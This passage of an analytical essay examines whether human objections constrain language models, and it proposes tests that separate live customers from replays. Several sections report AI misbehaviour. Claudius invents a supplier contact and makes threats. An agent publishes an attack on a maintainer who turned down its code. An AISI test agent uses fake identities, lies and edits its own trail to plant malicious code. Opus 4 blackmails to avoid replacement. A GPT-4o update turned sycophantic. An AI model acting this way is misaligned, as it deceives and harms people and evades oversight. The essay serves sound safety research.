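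Kumaran and colleagues found the same attachment in GPT-4o and o1-preview, while a small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. They suspect that training on human ratings makes models too deferential, but they didn't test models without that training. They distinguish their result from simple sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy should make a model give too much weight to both agreement and disagreement, but Gemma did so only with disagreement. All of these models are at least a year behind the strongest ones, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

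### Giving way to everyone

An assistant might raise its offer whenever a customer objects and at no other time. If half of its customers object, whether a customer objects gives one bit of information about what the assistant does next, the most possible for a choice between two actions. By the measure that Abel and colleagues call plasticity, customers could hardly influence the assistant more strongly.

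Yet its correction rate is zero, because it gives up correct and incorrect offers equally often. A customer who paid 90 dollars and received nothing gets a better offer, and so does a customer who received her parcel and complained anyway. Both customers influence the assistant without correcting it. An assistant that never changes its offer also has a correction rate of zero, but customers have no influence on it.

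An assistant that yields to every objection also can't be held to anything it says, because it will yield when someone objects to its last correction, as GPT-3.5 did over 9791. A customer could persuade it to go up to 90 dollars and then lose the money when a manager asked whether that was really necessary. In Brandom's terms, losing the customer's trust would be a sanction only if she had been able to rely on the assistant's word.

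Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, over the company's chat system. Customers talked it into many discounts, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

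The employee had a good reason and Claudius agreed with it, but the agreement did not last. Anthropic thinks Claudius's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Memory may have been part of the problem, because the shop's full history didn't fit in the model's context window and Claudius had to rely on notes. Claudius didn't always give in to customers, though. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that a nearby fridge had it for free, and it refused requests for harmful substances.

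### A supplier's employee who was never there

The same shop also provides an example of someone contradicting a model about the facts. On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a person called Sarah at Andon Labs, the company that restocked the shop. When a real employee pointed out that nobody of that name worked there, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". It also claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

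The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that also never took place. In that meeting, somebody supposedly told it that it had been modified, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and stopped claiming to be human.

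Claudius revised its account, but the new version was also invented. The employees' objections were correct and may have contributed to the change, but Claudius attributed it to a conversation it had made up. Anthropic does not know what started the episode or how Claudius recovered. Practical constraints did the most to limit the damage. People at Andon Labs did all the physical work, so an agreement with Sarah could not get anything stocked, and the email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

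### Code that a maintainer turned down

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change that made one operation about 36 per cent faster. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the project had labelled the task a "good first issue". Shambaugh closed the submission because the project had reserved the task for human contributors.

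Shambaugh's refusal kept the code out of matplotlib, but within hours the agent looked through his past contributions, published a post that accused him of prejudice, and linked to it under the closed submission. In *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun (2026) attributed the refusal to ego and insecurity and listed "Fight back" among the lessons learned. The agent mainly argued that people should judge code on its merits. That may be a reasonable principle, but it doesn't address the reason Shambaugh gave, which concerned whom the task was for.

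The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. In a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh worked out that the agent published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. The agent kept submitting code to other projects afterwards.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the attack or read it beforehand. The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which a later post on The Shamblog reproduces. The file described the agent as a programming god and included the instruction "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." With that instruction in its context, the agent was already likely to treat a refusal as an attack. The file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it, so it isn't clear which lines the operator wrote and which the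 agent wrote. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent.

If the agent did act on its own, Shambaugh's refusal clearly influenced it, since it wrote a post of about 1,100 words in response. But he could do little to hold it to account. Shambaugh compared this with a case at the news site Ars Technica, where a reporter who had used AI attributed invented quotations to him. The reporter apologised, the site admitted the error, and readers knew whom to blame. The agent wrote in a comment that an employer can warn or dismiss a subordinate, whereas an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. But an operator can also shut an agent down, which is the most effective measure. Shambaugh asked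 the operator to do this, and the agent's account then became inactive.

### A maintainer who kept refusing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including in cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters, as it often did for such tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

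In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public also warned openly that the code was malicious. The agent denied this and used another account it controlled to back up the denial. It edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It never gave the people it was dealing with a truthful account. The activity ended when AISI noticed unusual network traffic and stopped every run.

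The refusal therefore kept the code out of the project, but the agent did not change its aim and treated the refusal as an obstacle to get around. The warning affected what the agent wrote only by giving it something to deny. An agent that behaves this way could still pass a test of whether it takes account of objections, because it has to understand an objection well to write a convincing false answer to it.

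The conditions were unusual, and AISI warns against generalising from a few events. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents also went beyond the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well.

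In both open-source projects, a person controlled something the agent could not produce by writing. An agent can write text saying a maintainer approved its code, but the project's software accepts code only from someone with permission to add it. A customer usually has less power over a refund assistant. She can refuse 40 dollars and close her account, but she can't ensure that the assistant's next sentence is true or stop it from telling the next customer the same thing.

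### Whether the model takes the other party to be real

A live person might restrain an agent only if the agent believes the person is real. AISI could not establish whether its agent did, and its analysis found mixed evidence about when the agent understood that its actions affected the world outside the test. The technical report, which Willison partly reproduces, suggests that the agent had mistaken a real project for part of the exercise. If so, the agent may have treated the refusals of the project's maintainer, a real person, as part of the exercise too.

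In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had models work as email assistants at an invented company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of them tried to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test.

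The executive was equally fictional in both groups of runs, so he can't explain the difference. The model's belief about him could explain it, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the researchers did not assign the belief. The model judged whether it was in a test and then acted in the same run, so something earlier in its reasoning may have influenced both. A model that states it is in a test may also behave well because it expects to be graded, not because it cares less about being replaced.

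Still, Opus 4 behaved worse when it stated that the victim existed, which goes against the idea that a model will treat people better once it takes them to be real. AISI's agent, by contrast, may have harmed real people because it took them for part of an exercise. These findings are compatible, because a model may be careful when it expects to be graded and careless when it thinks nothing is at stake. Neither finding gives people much reason to expect that an agent will hold back just because it recognises them as real.

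Models can also be wrong about who exists. Claudius treated Sarah as real and threatened to drop its supplier when a real employee said she didn't exist. Gemma changed its answers on the advice of a model that Kumaran and colleagues had made up. Both models responded to how the text described the other party. The maintainers' refusals worked regardless of what the agents believed, because neither agent had permission to accept its own code.

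### When users' reactions changed the model

The objections described so far affected a model's behavior in at most one conversation or run. Training on people's reactions has wider effects, and in April 2025 OpenAI found that such training can make a model worse at handling disagreement. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the chatbot flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and on 28 April OpenAI began to restore the earlier version.

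OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added a new reward signal to the training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple calculation illustrates how this can happen. Let $w$ be the weight of users' ratings in the total reward:

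$$R=(1-w)\,R_{\text{main}}+w\,R_{\text{ratings}}$$

Suppose, with invented scores, that an honest answer gets 1.0 from the main signal and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.8 and 0.9. The honest answer earns the higher total when $w$ is below about 0.29. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher and nobody has asked for flattery.

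OpenAI's standard tests had not detected the sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

Users' ratings thus helped make the model more agreeable, and their complaints later led OpenAI to withdraw it. A thumbs-down shows only that a user disliked an answer, which may have been correct but unwelcome. The complaints described what was wrong with the model, and OpenAI could check whether they were justified.

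## Tests that would separate a real constraint from modelled text

The three views differ partly on what a constraint is, so a tester first has to turn them into conditions that a conversation could fail to meet. The text view is that a reply is only more text. The authorship view is that a reply constrains the model because the model did not write it. The answerability view is that only someone the speaker must answer to can resist. Together, these views yield seven criteria.

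### What each view requires

| Criterion | View that requires it | What would measure it | What could pass it falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did not write the reply | Authorship | The software's log of where each token came from | A die, or a copy of the same model |
| The reply carries information about the other party | Authorship | How well the reply predicts something the assistant can't see, such as the lowest refund the customer wrote down beforehand | A recording, which is informative about somebody who has left |
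| The reply depends on what the model said | Answerability, since an objection has to address the offer | Varying the offer at random and comparing the replies | A simulator or a simple scripted program |
| The model changes for good objections and holds against bad ones | Answerability | The correction rate, with good and bad objections in the same tone | An agent that understands an objection and uses it to lie better |
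| The effect outlasts the conversation | Answerability, since an offer has to stand | Whether the offer still holds in a new conversation | A stored note of something nobody said |
| Conduct tracks whether the party is in fact real | Text | Assigning real and unreal parties at random and comparing what the assistant does | Clues in the wording, or good behaviour in expectation of a grade |
| The speaker has something to lose | Answerability, in Birhane and McGann's version | What happens to the speaker afterwards | A model that writes that it is afraid |

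The text view requires only that the model's conduct track reality. Based on the argument from identical transcripts, it predicts that the model's conduct will never do so while the context stays the same.

Good objections tend to be more detailed than bad ones, so an assistant could pass a test by yielding to detail. A tester can avoid this by keeping the objection the same and changing the facts. For example, a customer disputing a refund offer writes "I paid 90 dollars" in every conversation, but the payment record, which the assistant can look up, shows 90 dollars in half of them and 40 in the rest. An assistant that raises its offer only when the record supports the customer is responding to whether the objection is correct. The tester should then object to the corrected offer too, to catch an assistant that yields every time.

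Tests of memory have a similar problem. If a customer returns the next day and mentions the 40 dollars she was offered, an agreeable assistant may confirm the offer even if it has no record of it. These tests should therefore include some returning customers who claim offers that the assistant never made.

A transcript can't show whether a speaker has something to lose, because a model can write that it dreads losing a customer, and a person with a lot at stake may write only "fine".

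### Infants who saw their mother live or in replay

Psychologists have compared live and recorded partners since the 1980s, beginning with babies. In 1985 Murray and Trevarthen reported an experiment in which infants of 6 to 12 weeks and their mothers saw each other over closed-circuit television. The researchers then played each infant a recording of its mother from the live part. Her face and voice were the same, but her behaviour no longer depended on what the infant did. The infants became upset, which suggested that they were sensitive to whether she was responding.

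Critics objected that the infants might have grown fussier as the session went on. Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999) tested this in *Expectancies for social contingency in 2-month-olds* by adding a second live period after the replay, with no visible break at either change. During the replay, the infants smiled less, looked at their mothers less and frowned more. Seven of the ten recovered when their mothers were live again, which growing fussiness would not explain.

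Not every study found the effect. In *Effects of Stimulus Contingency in Infant-Adult Interactions*, Hains and Muir (1996) showed 14 five-month-olds a 90-second replay of their mothers between two live periods, and these infants behaved no differently from 14 who had live contact throughout. In a second experiment, a stranger took the mother's place, and the infants did look less at the stranger's unresponsive image. Hains and Muir think infants form expectations from past experience with a person. If so, five months of experience with their mothers may well explain why the infants tolerated 90 seconds of odd behaviour from them.

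Braarud and Stormark (2006), in *Expression of negative affect during face-to-face interaction*, found that calmer infants looked at their mothers more than elsewhere when the mothers were live but not when they were replayed. More upset infants did not show this difference. The infants were sorted by how upset they became during the experiment, so the grouping was not independent of the treatment. Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022) review this research in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* and report that the effect appears at four months of age, or earlier in some studies. The effect seems to be real, but a study could easily miss it.

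Infants also notice timing. In *Early sensitivity to interpersonal timing*, Henning and Striano delayed the mother's image and voice by one second, so she still responded, but late. Infants looked at her 57.9 per cent of the time when she was live and 41.9 per cent when she was delayed, although they smiled and vocalised about as much. When the infants' image and voice were delayed instead, the mothers' behaviour did not change measurably. Henning and Striano suggest the mothers adjusted to their infants and were not disrupted by the delay. A helpful assistant may likewise adjust to a partner who isn't quite responding, and keep the conversation going on its own.

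Live contact can have lasting effects too. Terrace and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine-month-olds changed their babbling to follow their mothers' speech when their mothers responded to the babbling, but not when they heard recorded responses that weren't timed to it. In another, infants from English-speaking homes kept their ability to tell Mandarin sounds apart after 12 sessions with live speakers, but not after video or audio of the same people. The babbling result is better evidence about responsiveness, because a live speaker differs from a video in many ways besides being responsive.

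Testing a language model with a replay differs in two important ways from testing a baby. A mother's smile suits almost anything a baby does, so a replay of her stays plausible for a while, but a customer's recorded sentence may answer a question the model didn't ask. A model also can't notice a delay unless the software writes the time into its context.

### Finding a partner by touch alone

Adults have faced a stricter version of the problem. Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, use the term "perceptual crossing" for situations in which two people's acts of perceiving meet, as when they catch each other's eye. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) reduced this to almost nothing in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*. Two people each moved a cursor left and right along an invisible line, and felt a touch on a finger whenever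 it met something. Three things on the line felt exactly alike:

- the partner's cursor;
- an object that stayed still;
- a lure, which copied the partner's movements at a fixed distance.

The lure copied a person's movements, but the partner felt nothing when someone touched it and so never responded. Participants had to click whenever they thought they had met their partner.

Most clicks were correct because participants met each other more often than they met the lures. After any single contact, they were about as likely to click on the lure as on the partner, so they could not tell the two apart. When two participants touched, both turned back to touch again, which kept them together. A lure drifted away because the person moving it had felt nothing.

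Researchers still disagree about what this shows, and *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* (Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues, 2016) sets out both sides. On one account, the interaction itself accounted for the partners' success at the task, so part of social understanding lies in the interaction between people rather than in either person. Critics answer that the interaction only brought the partners together, and that each person still made her own judgment, which was often wrong. Automatic clicks at regular intervals would have hit the partner most of the time.

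Lenay and Stewart later gave each object its own sound and asked participants afterwards which sound had been the partner's. Participants answered well, but they could have simply noticed which moving object's sound came up most often. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami therefore left out the sounds in their 2014 study, *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*. They told 17 pairs to help each other and allowed each player one click per one-minute trial. The median player was right in 92 per cent of clicks. A touch from the partner led to a click 1.17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.65 per cent for the lure.

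So these players could tell the partner from the other objects to some extent. Overall, 88 per cent of their clicks were right. Clicks that ignored the kind of object would have been right about 73 per cent of the time, because 73 per cent of all contacts were with the partner. Most of the players' accuracy therefore still came from meeting the partner more often.

Froese and colleagues also asked players how clearly they felt their partner's presence, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 3.11 when both players clicked correctly, 2.75 when only one did and 2.89 after a wrong click. Players who clicked wrongly therefore felt a partner at least as clearly as players who clicked correctly when their partner did not. *The Feeling Is Mutual*, a later study with a similar set-up, likewise links clear awareness to mutual rather than one-sided recognition.

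Deschamps and colleagues concede that the two players might have recognised each other separately, but doubt it because correct clicks came so close together. If the partners had clicked independently at the overall success rate, both would have been right in about 112 of the 255 trials. Both were right in 131, though differences in skill between pairs could explain some of the excess.

As in the touch experiments, totals can mislead in tests of a language model. An assistant may behave better with live customers than with recordings only because live conversations stay coherent for longer, even if it detects nothing about who is there. A tester therefore has to compare the assistant's behavior in similar situations, as those experiments did by counting clicks per contact.

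### Judges who can only read

Nobody appears to have published either experiment with a language model as the participant. In the closest studies, judges read finished transcripts and decide which user was real. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding agents with simulated users, four people compared pairs of sessions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 46 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 40.5 to 51.6 per cent, is consistent both with guessing and with judges being right nearly 60 per cent of the time.

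*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) found that the *SWE-Together* simulator tended to give passive replies throughout a session, so readers can miss real differences. *SWE-WhatIf* used a model, GPT-6 Luna, as its judge. For a simulator that had little more than the user's goal, Luna's verdicts differed from chance by 42.2 points on single turns and 44.4 on whole sessions, so it presumably picked the real user more than 90 per cent of the time. Training can remove such clues. In *TRACER*, people identified the real customer in over 98 per cent of comparisons with general-purpose models, but in only 49.5 per cent with the trained simulator.

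These judges can't ask the user anything. *ConvApparel* (2026), which tests simulated shoppers, tells its judging model to work as "a forensic analyst" on a fixed record, not as a judge who can ask questions. A replay uses a real customer's recorded words, so as long as they fit the conversation, no one could tell it from a live customer by reading the record.

### A proposed test of live partners against replays

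A proposed test would put a language model in the infant's place in Murray and Trevarthen's experiment and let the model ask questions.

A live customer discusses a real order with the refund assistant and keeps any refund she obtains, so a refusal costs her money. The software saves the context after her fourth message, and she continues the conversation to the end. Later, the testers restart the assistant from the saved context and send it her remaining messages in order, regardless of its replies. Both versions start from the same tokens, and the model has no memory of the live conversation, so the objection that the infants had grown tired has no equivalent here.

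The replayed customer lines have to fit what the assistant says. If the assistant asks for an order number and the customer answers "Thanks, that works", the mismatch is obvious, and the test would measure only whether the model detects nonsense. Before the scored run, testers can let the assistant continue from the saved context 20 times and keep the recording only if the customer's next lines suit nearly all of those continuations.

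Letting the software pick a fitting line after reading the assistant's latest message would spoil the test, because the reply would then depend on what the assistant said and would no longer be a replay. Throwing out runs in which the lines stopped fitting would also spoil it, because testers would lose the runs in which the assistant had asked a revealing question.

If the recorded lines fit the conversation, only a probing question can reveal that they are recorded. "Would you like 30 dollars on your card and 15 in credit, or the other way round?" is a better probe than "Are you sure?", because hardly any recorded lines could pass as an answer to it. The first message the assistant writes after the saved point should not differ between the two versions, except by chance. A consistent difference would reveal a fault in the set-up, such as a label that only the replay has.

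Testers would record how often the assistant asks a revealing question without prompting, and what it does when the answer doesn't fit. It might ask again, pass the case to a person or close the account anyway. They would also ask the model whether the customer had been live, using a copy of each finished conversation so that the question couldn't affect its conduct.

The verdicts need a score that doesn't reward a model for suspecting everyone. Let $H$ be the share of replays that the model detects and $F$ the share of live partners that it wrongly flags. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is

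$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model detects 70 of 100 replays and wrongly flags 20 of 100 live partners. Then

$$d'=z(0.70)-z(0.20)=0.524-(-0.842)\approx1.37$$

A model that guesses scores zero, however often it outputs "replay". With 100 conversations of each kind, a model that detected 90 replays but also flagged 47 live partners as replays would score about 1.36. This is almost the same sensitivity as a score of 1.37, but with a much stronger tendency to output "replay". At this sample size, the 95 per cent interval around 1.37 runs from roughly 1.0 to 1.75.

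Scoring conversations with and without a revealing question separately can show whether probing made the difference. Suppose the assistant asked such a question in 75 of the replays and detected 66 of those, but detected only 4 of the 25 in which it didn't ask. If it mistook 20 per cent of live partners for replays whether or not it had asked, its sensitivity would be 2.02 with a question and slightly below zero without one. Because the assistant chose when to ask, testers should also instruct it to ask in a random half of the conversations.

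In some runs, a second model should play the customer. It can answer questions, so an assistant that judges only by whether the customer responds to it should treat this customer as live. If the assistant still flags the customer as not live, it is probably reacting to style. Human clerks should take the test as well. They seldom check whether a customer is a recording, and a low rate of probing by the assistant means little if theirs is equally low.

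A good score would establish that a live customer can limit a model over a conversation in a way that her recording can't, even though identical contexts would still produce identical probabilities. The result would support the authorship view most if the assistant also stopped treating the recorded "no" as evidence about a present customer. The test can't measure everything the answerability view requires, since an assistant could detect every replay and still break its promises to live customers.

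### The four refusals against the criteria

Some of the criteria depend on who wrote "No, I am closing my account". Others depend on what the assistant does in response, and the table marks these with a condition.

| Criterion | Live customer | Recording | Second model | Assistant's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model did not write the reply | Met | Met | Met, though doubtful for a copy of the same model | Not met |
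| The reply carries information about the other party | Met | Only about the person in the recording | Only about private instructions, if it has any | Not met |
| The reply depends on what the model said | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
| The model changes for good objections and holds against bad ones | If it follows her reasons | If the recorded objection happens to fit | If it follows the reasons given | It may correct itself, but nobody has objected |
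| The effect outlasts the conversation | If the company stores the offer or retrains the model | If the company stores or trains on the replay | If the company stores or trains on the exchange | If the software stores it, which would preserve a refusal nobody made |
| Conduct tracks whether the party is in fact real | If it treats the refusal as hers | If it finds out that nobody is answering | If it can tell a simulator from a person | If it disregards the refusal |
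| The speaker has something to lose | The customer does. The assistant does not, on Birhane and McGann's account | Nobody in the present exchange | Neither model | Not met |
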